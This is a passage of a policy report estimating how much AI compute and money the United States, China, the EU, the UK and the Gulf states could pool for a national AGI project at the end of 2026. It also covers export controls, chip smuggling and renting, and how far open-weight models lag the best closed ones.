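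Officials may already have considered using the Act against Nvidia. *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (2026) describes a Washington Post report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and others discussed using it as leverage over Nvidia's board before Jensen Huang's reinstatement as chief executive in November. The Pentagon said the discussions "never happened". The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* points out that the Act gives the president no say over a company's personnel. However, an unnamed official said the Act could force Nvidia to shift production to military projects.

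An order of that kind would give the government first claim on new chips, and similar orders could do the same for turbines and transformers, but none of this would speed up production. Taking over chips that companies have already installed would be a bigger legal step. Berg and Ho believed that the government could use the Act to requisition power supplies, but Congress let the Act's original requisition powers lapse in 1953. The government might get much of the same result with a priority order for computing time, which would displace the cloud companies' other customers. The companies would probably challenge such an order in court.

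The government could also seek compute through ownership of AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that President Trump was open to the government taking partial stakes in them. A minority stake would give the government influence over a company, but not the right to redirect its chips.

### War, preparation and local opposition

A war over Taiwan is the event most likely to make Washington launch a crash project, and it could also cut off the supply of new chips. Berg and Ho mention this as a reason their estimate might be too high. A cutoff would hurt a project that depended on buying new chips far more than one that pooled existing ones, since the 23 to 28 million chips already running would keep working, though they would be very hard to replace as they failed.

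Money can't easily shorten the preparation for a large training run. Developers first do a series of smaller runs to find out which methods still work as the model grows. Berg and Ho suggest that GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more people than OpenAI expected partly because such steps are difficult. A run on all the pooled chips would be a few hundred times larger than Grok 4's. If engineers tested each tenfold increase, and each test took six months, the main run couldn't begin for at least a year. Money also can't easily speed up alignment research wherever one result depends on another.

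Local opposition would matter most for new sites. Two utilities fought Amazon's plan to take 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, arguing that Amazon would avoid shared grid costs. Political disputes often delay transmission lines. Berg and Ho expected that people living near the project would hardly notice it, but they assumed it would use 7.4 gigawatts. They also observe that the original Manhattan Project forced homeowners to move. A government would find that much harder to justify in peacetime, especially for data centres that private companies had been building anyway.

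### What Washington has launched

The largest federal AI programme is the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. It aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The Department of Energy leads it, and more than a dozen agencies take part. By July 2026, agencies had committed over $5 billion, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). That sum is about 2% of one year's spending at the Apollo level and is spread across hundreds of separate research projects.

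Companies have also contributed. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports pledges of $2.4 billion from 11 partners, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $200 million from OpenAI. If all of it were computing time at the late-November price, it would pay for about 93,000 H100s for a year, fewer than OpenAI had at the end of 2023.

IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* describes a request for $1.2 billion in 2027 for a new Department of Energy office that would support the Genesis Mission and build AI supercomputers. The House signalled that it would not provide the extra money, and the Senate was still deliberating.

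Two initiatives from the autumn sound closer to an AGI project than they are. An executive order of 29 September told agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). At the order's launch, the vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as a task force that will consult companies, religious organisations and the public.

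If the incentive assumption holds, we would expect the US government to spend more, since it has the most money and the strongest security motive. It may not believe AGI is close enough or decisive enough to justify an Apollo-sized budget, or it may see no need to pay for something American companies are already financing. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misleading AI policymakers. The analogy certainly fits badly on funding, because AI companies are spending several times the Manhattan Project's budget and no company was spending on that scale to build a bomb in 1942. If the government is spending little because companies are already paying, its current budget is weak evidence of what it would do if they ran out of money or a rival state pulled ahead.

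### What a national project could obtain at the end of 2026

| | United States |
|---|---|
| Money per year | about $256 billion at Apollo's peak share of GDP, though Congress has approved nothing close to this |
| Chips (H100-equivalents) | 23 to 28 million running, owned by five companies |
| Largest run with half the chips, 100 days | 4.0 × 10²⁸ to 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| The same run over nine months | 1.1 × 10²⁹ to 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
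| Runs out first | political and legal authority over the companies' chips, then the chips themselves |

Under the same assumptions, these runs are three to four times as large as Alphabet's. At the fivefold annual growth of recent years, the leading developers would close that gap on their own in eight to ten months. Berg and Ho similarly estimated in 2025 that consolidation alone would bring growth in training compute forward by about a year. A government that spent a year in court with the companies, or connecting their data centres, would have lost most of the advantage before its run began.

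## China: ample money, fewer advanced chips

The Chinese government has more power over its companies than the US government does, and could probably pool their AI chips with less resistance, but it would have far fewer chips. Although China has the world's second-largest economy and several very rich technology companies, US export controls keep Nvidia and other American suppliers from selling it their best products. In 2026, China is probably getting less than half the compute that the same money would buy in the United States.

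### What China spends

In *Examining China's AI Financing*, the research firm Rhodium Group expects Chinese companies to invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, and $193 billion in 2027. ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, accounts for the largest part of the 2026 increase. Feng (2026) reported in May, in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, that the company would also spend a larger share of its budget on Chinese chips.

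Rhodium Group estimates American data centre investment at around $800 billion, so the Chinese total of $139 billion is about 17% of that. The gap is smaller relative to GDP. China's GDP is roughly $20 trillion, so its investment is 0.7% of GDP, close to the 0.8% that the United States spent on NASA at the peak of Apollo.

*AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) describes government plans for $532 billion of investment over five years, or about $106 billion a year. Much of this may be money that companies already intend to spend, so adding it to their planned spending could count the same money twice. The target of 9,800 exaflops is equivalent to 9.8 million H100s if officials count 16-bit operations, as seems likely. OpenAI alone should have about 7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026.

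Tencent's accounts are some of the best evidence on whether money or chips hold China back. The company's capital expenditure trended lower in 2025 because it struggled to get AI chips, according to Rhodium Group. Alibaba, which designs its own chips and has more access to data centres abroad, did not have this problem. More chips became available in 2026, and Tencent's investment in the second quarter was 176% higher than a year earlier.

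Money is becoming tighter, though. 虎嗅网's *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026) reports that Alibaba and Tencent together invested 120 billion yuan ($18 billion) in the second quarter, and that both had negative free cash flow. Tencent's would have been positive without its advance payments for computing power, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти залучають понад $50 млрд на розвиток ШІ* (2026). The same article adds up the money that four companies have raised or are seeking, including a $29.6 billion loan to ByteDance, $10.2 billion from new Alibaba shares, and at least $11.9 billion for the AI developer DeepSeek.

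Chinese developers also have much less revenue to show investors. Sales by the companies' AI labs cover less than 8% of this year's investment, according to *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium Group report, thinks that financing will probably matter more than chip controls in the long run. DeepSeek's founder has said, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models" (quoted in Stan (2026), *China’s AI financing gap*).

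### Counting the chips

No official body publishes a full count of China's AI chips. The most detailed public estimate is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up chips from every source to get 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk article estimates the total from the compute needed to train and run China's models, and gets nearly the same number.

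The table extends this estimate to the end of 2026. The last column is a rough projection.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents through 2025 | 90% range | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | about 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 100,000 to 500,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | about 300,000 |
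| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | up to 1 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million | 1.5 to 2.9 million |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. The other 250,000 or so in the domestic production figure would come from smaller makers, if they keep pace with Huawei. The smuggling figure is roughly ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025, on the assumption that smuggling continues at that rate. The figure for legal imports is a guess. Nvidia began shipping H200s, which have the same peak speed as H100s, to China in August.

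On these assumptions, China would have access to about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, or 10% of the roughly 50 million that chip makers have sold worldwide. Given the uncertainty in ChinaTalk's starting figure, the total could be from 3 million to 8 million, and the share from about 7% to 15%.

Other estimates for chips inside China are fairly close to ChinaTalk's. Excluding rented compute, ChinaTalk estimates that China had the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 9% of the world total. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to put China's share of compute acquired since 2022 at about 10%. A reader commenting on the ChinaTalk article cited a Chinese government speech that gave the country's AI computing capacity as 1.59 million petaFLOPS at the end of 2025. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals 1.59 million H100s.

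何映辰 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成*, reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips, which is larger than its share of computing power. Many of its chips are slow, partly because the export controls allowed only slow ones. From late 2023 until April 2025, the main Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could legally buy was the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk estimates that they bought 1.5 million H20s, which together equal 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed. But the H20 has fast memory, so it is more useful for running models for customers than this conversion suggests.

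Most of the uncertainty about China's compute comes from smuggling and renting. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. It later found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of a single plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips.

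Renting is even harder to measure, because cloud companies don't publish how much of their compute goes to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100-equivalents and an upper bound of 9 million. The upper bound is an estimate of how much could be available to rent, so it is a poor guide to how much Chinese companies actually use.

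Distance seems to be less of an obstacle to large training runs on chips rented abroad than ChinaTalk suggests. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers could do such runs because of the delay in sending data between distant sites, but a run can stay within one foreign data centre. Epoch AI's work on linking American sites also suggests that distance alone need not prevent a very large run. A reader of the ChinaTalk article suggested that Chinese restrictions on exporting data are a bigger obstacle.

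On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to restrict this practice with a rule on chip exports to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies (The Straits Times, *US to curb China’s access to AI chips*, 2026). A data centre's supplier needs a licence if one site, or several connected ones, would provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (박지은, *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준*, 2026). An H100 has about 15,800 of these units, so the limit is around 760 H100s. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, that many chips could perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eighth of the estimated training compute of GPT-4. The rule covers exports and transfers of chips, so it will probably restrict new capacity more than chips that data centres have already installed.

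### How export controls raise the cost of a FLOP

Export controls limit the supply of chips to China and also make each unit of compute more expensive. In the formula for converting money into compute, they raise the price of a chip, lower its speed and reduce utilisation.

Huawei has to use a less advanced manufacturing process because its manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the best lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. SMIC's leading process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects the gap to last until at least 2030. Huawei needs more silicon to match the speed of Nvidia's chips, and larger pieces of silicon are more likely to contain a defect that ruins them. SMIC could print finer circuits by repeating steps on its older machines, but this would slow production and raise costs.

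Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's best 2026 chip, the Ascend 950DT, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. The B300 is 6.75 times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic, so it provides 3.4 times as much computing speed per dollar. If Huawei's less mature software also limited its chips to 30% utilisation, compared with 40% for Nvidia's, each FLOP would cost 4.5 times as much on the Ascend 950DT as on the B300.

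That figure depends heavily on the assumed price, and 4-bit arithmetic suits running models better than training them. The two chips have the same memory bandwidth per dollar, so Huawei's may be competitive for work that mostly involves moving data. Chinese chips also haven't always been poor value. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Huawei's earlier Ascend 910B had a third of the H100's speed at a third of its price.

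Smuggled and restricted chips have other drawbacks. Nvidia won't repair a smuggled cluster, and one faulty chip can hold up thousands of others in a training run. To comply with the first export controls, Nvidia gave the H800 slower connections between chips than the H100, so the H800 has lower utilisation.

Supply remains the larger problem. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents are less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce this year. High-bandwidth memory is the scarce part. Huawei is using up its stock of foreign memory in 2026, and half of its chips this year use a slower kind of memory.

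Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, but this may not help Huawei catch up. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing speed per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two 2028 figures gives Nvidia a 99-fold advantage, so Huawei would produce about 1% as much compute using only Chinese memory. Smuggling in ten times China's domestic memory supply would raise that to only about 11%. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, similarly estimates that Huawei's output in 2027 would be only 2% of Nvidia's, even assuming Huawei makes four million AI chips that year.

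DeepSeek plans to use 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Hart. At Epoch AI's assumed price, the chips would cost $3.2 billion, which DeepSeek could pay from its new funding round. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of them in 2026, so DeepSeek would need half the year's output. The 160,000 chips would match about 80,000 H100s in computing power. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, they could perform 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little over half the compute of Grok 4's training run in 2025.

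### Strong models on small budgets

Chinese developers have nevertheless built models close to the best American ones, some on budgets that are tiny by American standards. Two of these developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent. Denain and Wu combined the disclosures with estimates of the compute used in each company's final training runs.

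| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months ending | December 2024 | September 2025 | June 2025 |
| Development compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs, in dollars | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |

The usual explanation for the small budgets is that a follower avoids much of the leader's experimentation. A leader might test ten ways of improving a model before finding one that works at full scale, and a follower can go straight to that one. Sometimes just knowing that a result is possible helps. A follower can also train on the answers of a leader's model, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for this purpose.

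Followers should therefore spend a larger share on final runs, but the table gives this only weak support. Even MiniMax's high share includes an expensive video model, and drops to about 12% without the company's video models. (Denain and Wu call this a lower bound, because they couldn't also remove the research behind those models.)

MiniMax and Z.ai spent less than OpenAI on development compute mainly because they trained much smaller or cheaper models. Skipping experiments explains less of the difference. OpenAI spent 35 times as much as MiniMax. Its final runs cost 15 times as much, and the remaining factor of 2.4 arises because final runs made up a smaller share of its spending. OpenAI spent 23 times as much as Z.ai, and its final runs cost 18 times as much.

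Those models could still be good because the cost of a given level of performance keeps falling. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. Together, these improvements cut training costs about fourfold a year. At that rate, a company spending $32 million on final training runs would need about two years to match what OpenAI got for $480 million. The best Chinese models have been only months behind, so other factors must also have helped, such as distillation or larger budgets at companies like Alibaba.

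Chinese companies act as if clever engineering cannot replace chips. Even DeepSeek, the company most famous for training cheaply, began building a large data centre after raising money, according to an article from 虎嗅网.

The first company to build an AGI will have nobody to copy, so MiniMax's budget indicates only what a second or third AGI might require. To build one first, a Chinese developer would also have to run the experiments that the leader runs, with a fraction of the leader's chips. It might find a more efficient method, but its record as a follower would not be evidence that it could.

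### How far behind the best open models are

The best measure of how well following the leaders works is the gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The leading open-weight models are Chinese. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first public closed model that scored at least as high on an index of several tests.

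On 3 December the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. An earlier Anthropic model had reached Kimi's level 64 days before Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

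Other measures give larger gaps.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro when Moonshot released the weights | 2.1 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December | 3.1 months |
| Epoch AI | general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | length of tasks that models can complete | 4.4 months |
| Barry | cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
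| *How far behind are open models?* | tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows, from *How far behind are open models?*, suggest that scores on public tests overstate how capable open models are. Their developers may have trained on the questions, or chosen methods that do well on familiar tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a larger gap in cyber skills than the general indexes show. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the real lag longer.

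There is no clear sign that the gap is closing. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in early 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the shortest lag of these, at 64 days, but a single release doesn't establish a trend. Epoch AI's average gap widened from three months to four, a change that *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls slight. However, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. If that continued, open models would catch up. Mozilla also says the gap resets with every release cycle, which fits Raschka's figures better.

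The gap could widen if Chinese developers find it harder to follow the leaders. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability. Revenue pays for the next model, and Chinese developers have little of it.

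A lag of a few months also corresponds to a large difference in compute. Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year and methods have improved threefold a year, so the leaders' effective compute grows about 15-fold a year. At that rate, a four-month lag is a factor of 2.5 and a nine-month lag is a factor of nearly 8. This makes China's short lag less surprising, given that it has only about a tenth of the world's compute.

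### Who gains from cheaper training

Better methods and hardware reduce the cost of reproducing any ability that an existing model has. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $2 billion at the late-November rental price and 40% utilisation. The table shows how quickly the cost of matching its result would fall, and how far the leaders would advance over the same period, if Epoch AI's trends continued.

| Year | Cost of matching the 2026 model | Leaders' effective compute, compared with 2026 |
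|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.0 billion | 1 |
| 2027 | $500 million | 15 times |
| 2028 | $124 million | 225 times |
| 2029 | $31 million | 3,400 times |

In 2026, perhaps a dozen or two companies and governments could pay for this model. By 2029, a company with MiniMax's 2025 budget could. If the 2026 model were an AGI, the number of actors able to build one would grow every year, and each would decide separately whether to pay the alignment tax. Export controls could delay this by raising the cost of compute, but at these rates, about 13 months of progress would offset a 4.5-fold cost disadvantage.

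Leading companies gain from the same progress. A method that lets a small company train the 2026 model for a quarter of the cost lets a large one put four times as much effective compute into its next model. The leaders can also keep their best methods secret while studying the papers and weights that Chinese developers publish. Cheaper training helps followers match last year's models, but it doesn't necessarily bring them closer to the leaders.

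The comparison would change if more compute stopped producing better models, or if ability beyond some point no longer mattered, because followers would then catch up with the leader. AGI might be such a point for some purposes, since a second system able to do nearly all intellectual work could compete with the first even if it were somewhat worse. But the leader could use the months before the second system arrived to run many copies of its AGI, including on AI research.

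### What China could obtain at the end of 2026

About 3 million of the 5 million H100-equivalents available to China should be running inside the country, after allowing for installation. The table assumes the government or a group of companies pools half of them. The lower figures use 20% utilisation to allow for weaker software and mixed hardware, and the higher figures use 40%.

| | China |
|---|---|
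| Money per year | $139 billion of AI infrastructure investment in 2026, with $193 billion expected in 2027 |
| Chips (H100-equivalents) | about 5 million (plausibly 3 to 8 million), including 1 to 2 million rented abroad |
| Largest run with half the chips running in China, 100 days | 2.6 × 10²⁷ to 5.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| The same run over nine months | 7 × 10²⁷ to 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Runs out first | advanced chips, with money not far behind |

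Anthropic could do a larger 100-day run with half its fleet, and an American national project could do one at least eight times as large. Pooling would also be harder than the table implies, because China's chips are of many kinds and its sites are small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

Chinese companies are adding roughly 1.5 to 1.9 million H100-equivalents inside the country in 2026. At the $33,000 that Alphabet spends for each, including buildings, $139 billion would have bought 4.2 million. Part of the difference arises because some of the money pays for foreign data centres or for chips that will arrive later. The rest is a fair measure of how much the export controls reduce China's compute.

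But 4.2 million would be only 14% of what the world is buying in 2026. Even without export controls, China's current spending would leave it far behind the United States. Its companies might well spend more if they could buy the chips they wanted. Tencent spent more as soon as chips became available.

More public money would do little in the short term. An extra $160 billion, the same share of GDP as Apollo at its peak, could not make Huawei's memory suppliers expand quickly, and bidding for smuggled chips would mostly increase smugglers' profits. The money could pay for memory plants and chip factories that open in 2028 or later, and Rhodium Group expects any further state investment to go mainly into chips. Beijing has also held back some demand for American chips, since it has urged companies to buy Chinese chips even when they could get better American ones.

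US policy could change China's access to compute faster than Chinese policy can. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, considers a deal with China, strict enforcement of export controls, and a middle path, which Rhodium thinks is more likely. A US decision to allow large sales of H200s could give China more compute within a year than its own chip industry is likely to add.

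## Middle powers and alliances

China has capable AI developers but too few advanced chips. Rich partners of the United States, such as the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), can usually buy American chips with the US government's permission, but they have no leading AI company of their own. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude that no state outside the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier capability. One of their reasons is cost, which is the easiest to check.

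### The price of one gigawatt

Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at almost $40 billion. They rely largely on a consultancy, but better sources give similar figures. Epoch AI estimates $38 billion, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said about $50 billion. A gigawatt can power enough Nvidia GB200s to equal about 1.2 million H100s, so $40 billion comes to $33,000 per H100-equivalent, the same as Alphabet spends.

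The same consultancy expects a leading model to cost $1 billion to $3 billion to train by late 2027, which looks high. The record training cost was around $400 million in July 2026 and has doubled about once a year, so at that rate it would only just reach $1 billion by then.

The table uses round figures for GDP and defence spending in 2026. Its last column shows the cost of matching the 5 to 6 gigawatts that OpenAI and Anthropic should each have at the end of the year. The UAE publishes too little about its defence budget for a useful comparison.

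| | GDP | One gigawatt, share of GDP | One gigawatt, share of a year's defence spending | 5 to 6 gigawatts, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $4.2 trillion | 1.0% | 44% | 4.8% to 5.7% |
| European Union | $22 trillion | 0.2% | 9% | 0.9% to 1.1% |
| UAE | $0.6 trillion | 6.7% | unknown | 33% to 40% |

A state could also rent compute. At the five-year contract rates that Cape Fear Advisors calculated, a gigawatt costs $10 billion to $19 billion a year, or 0.2% to 0.4% of British GDP. That would be a large expense for the British government, but it has spent more on other things. The UAE has reportedly put $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, enough for more than three gigawatts.

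The state could do a training run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by running all 1.2 million H100-equivalents for 100 days at 40% utilisation. The largest run of late 2026 is probably between 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so one gigawatt is enough for a final run of frontier size. But that run would leave no chips for experiments, and in 2024 OpenAI spent about ten times as much on development compute as on its final runs. Anthropic has about four times as many chips as this state would, and OpenAI has about six times as many.

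The gap would also grow while the state was building. If the site took 18 months to build and opened with chips whose efficiency had improved in line with Epoch AI's trend, it would have 1.7 million H100-equivalents. By then, Anthropic would have about 25 million and OpenAI about 36 million, if their compute only tripled each year.

### Building last year's model

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a determined state "can always build last year's model" because the cost of matching an existing model keeps falling. They estimate that by 2026 a few million dollars would be enough to reproduce a model that had cost tens of millions to train three years earlier. If anything, their estimate is too high, since at Epoch AI's rates of cost decline, matching GPT-4's $40 million training run after three years would cost about $600,000.

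Grok 4, released in July 2025, is a harder test. Its training took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and by December 2026 better methods should have reduced the compute needed to match it to about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That would take 31,000 H100s for 100 days and cost about $220 million at the late-November rental price. Britain's leading public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, draws 5 megawatts, enough for about 5,000 H100-equivalents, so it would need 20 months. The British government could easily afford to rent the chips instead, so the argument holds if cost is the only consideration.

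Staying only a year behind is harder. The leaders' effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, so a follower with up-to-date methods needs about a fifteenth of the leaders' current compute to match their models of a year ago. The amount the follower needs grows fivefold each year because the leaders' training runs do. On this trend, 100-day runs on one gigawatt would become too small between mid-2028 and mid-2029. By then, a site ordered in December 2026 would have been open for a year at most.

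The calculation also assumes that the state's researchers know the best current methods. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that money alone does not buy the leading laboratories' know-how. They cite an April 2026 index from the Center for a New American Security in which all fifty top-ranked models came from the United States or China. Several other countries could have paid for such a model, so something other than cost must have stopped them.

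Middle powers may see little reason to train their own models because they can download better ones for free. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the best closed model. A state that downloads such a model needs only the hardware to run it, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for the earlier Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic infrastructure for running models on sensitive government work would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Training its own model is worth the extra expense mainly if the state wants to control how the model is trained and aligned.

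### Europe's gigafactories

The EU's main programme is a plan for up to seven "AI gigafactories". Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes four sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000. If all seven are built, they would have at least 600,000 chips in total, compared with about 550,000 already in SpaceX's Colossus 2.

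If the chips are as fast as GB200s, the seven sites would hold 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At Alphabet's cost per chip, the programme's headline budget of €30 billion ($34 billion) would pay for only about a million. Either way, the whole programme would use roughly one gigawatt of power.

Most of the €30 billion is not yet committed. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), private investors must finance each site in full upfront. The EU promises to buy computing time once a site is running, up to 17% of the cost of its computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match this. The EU has committed €1 billion, which the matching national money raises to about €2 billion. Another €4 billion from the EU depends on its next long-term budget.

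Investors have been slow to bid. EuroHPC, the joint EU body that runs the tender, opened bidding on 30 July with a deadline of 12 November. In October it moved the deadline to 3 December because it had received no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). It then extended the deadline for one of the two lots to 4 February 2027, to give governments time to approve their contributions (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). EuroHPC expects sites to open within 18 months of selection, so the first should open in the second half of 2028.

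Europe's electricity costs matter less than its politicians suggest. Power can cost two or three times as much in the EU as in the United States or China, according to a European Commission report cited in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). But energy made up only 2% to 6% of development costs for the models that Cottier and colleagues studied, so tripling its price would add at most 12% to those costs. Getting a large enough grid connection is probably the bigger problem.

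### Mistral and the United Kingdom

The French company Mistral is Europe's best-known developer of large AI models. McNeil reports that it runs one of the largest AI data centres in the EU but has not kept pace with OpenAI or DeepSeek. The size of the data centre may be part of the reason. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) describes a gigafactory as about four times as powerful as the largest data centre in the EU. This would give Mistral no more than about 25,000 advanced chips at that site. In 100 days they could perform 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than half the compute used to train Grok 4. Mistral and its rivals can all rent more compute elsewhere.

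If the EU wanted a European AGI, it could give Mistral all the public computing time at the gigafactories. If the public share is about a third, in line with the purchase commitments, Mistral would get 1.2 × 10²⁷ to 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. That would be enough for a frontier training run in 2026, but the leading developers should be using far more by late 2028. The start-ups and researchers the EU intends the time for would get none of it.

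The British government has promised £2 billion to expand public computing by 2030, about a fifteenth of the cost of one gigawatt. Woodward and Rogoyski also list £500 million to invest in British AI companies and a £750 million supercomputer planned for 2030. A group of British firms is training an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, which could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is slightly less than GPT-4's training took, but with 2026 methods it should be enough to train a much better model.

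Woodward and Rogoyski compare Isambard-AI with a frontier cluster that draws 25 to 35 times as much power. This comparison is out of date, and it again relies partly on the consultancy. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and probably draws around 100 to 150 times as much power as Isambard-AI.

### The Gulf projects

The Gulf states have shown more willingness to spend. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced plans for a five-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 leads the project with American partners, and its first phase is a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE (U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025)). Two buildings for the first 200 megawatts are complete and being tested, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.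 If filled with GB200s, they would hold about 240,000 H100-equivalents.

The other 4.8 gigawatts are less certain. The full campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, as Zanon (2026) calculates in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. War is another risk. In September, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the UAE would replace the campus with smaller, hardened sites after Iran named it as a target.

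In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company HUMAIN plans to invest more than $100 billion in 2.2 gigawatts of data centres. That is over $45 billion per gigawatt, in line with the budget above. However, Woodward and Rogoyski list the plan's execution as a risk.

### Hosting compute and controlling it

A country can host a gigawatt of AI chips and still be unable to use them as it likes. It needs an American export licence to import most of them, and it depends on the same suppliers for replacements and spare parts. *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure* (Ceccarelli, 2026) puts the EU's dependence on foreign AI technology at about 100%. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help secure chips, but all three companies are American, and the letters would not override a US export ban.

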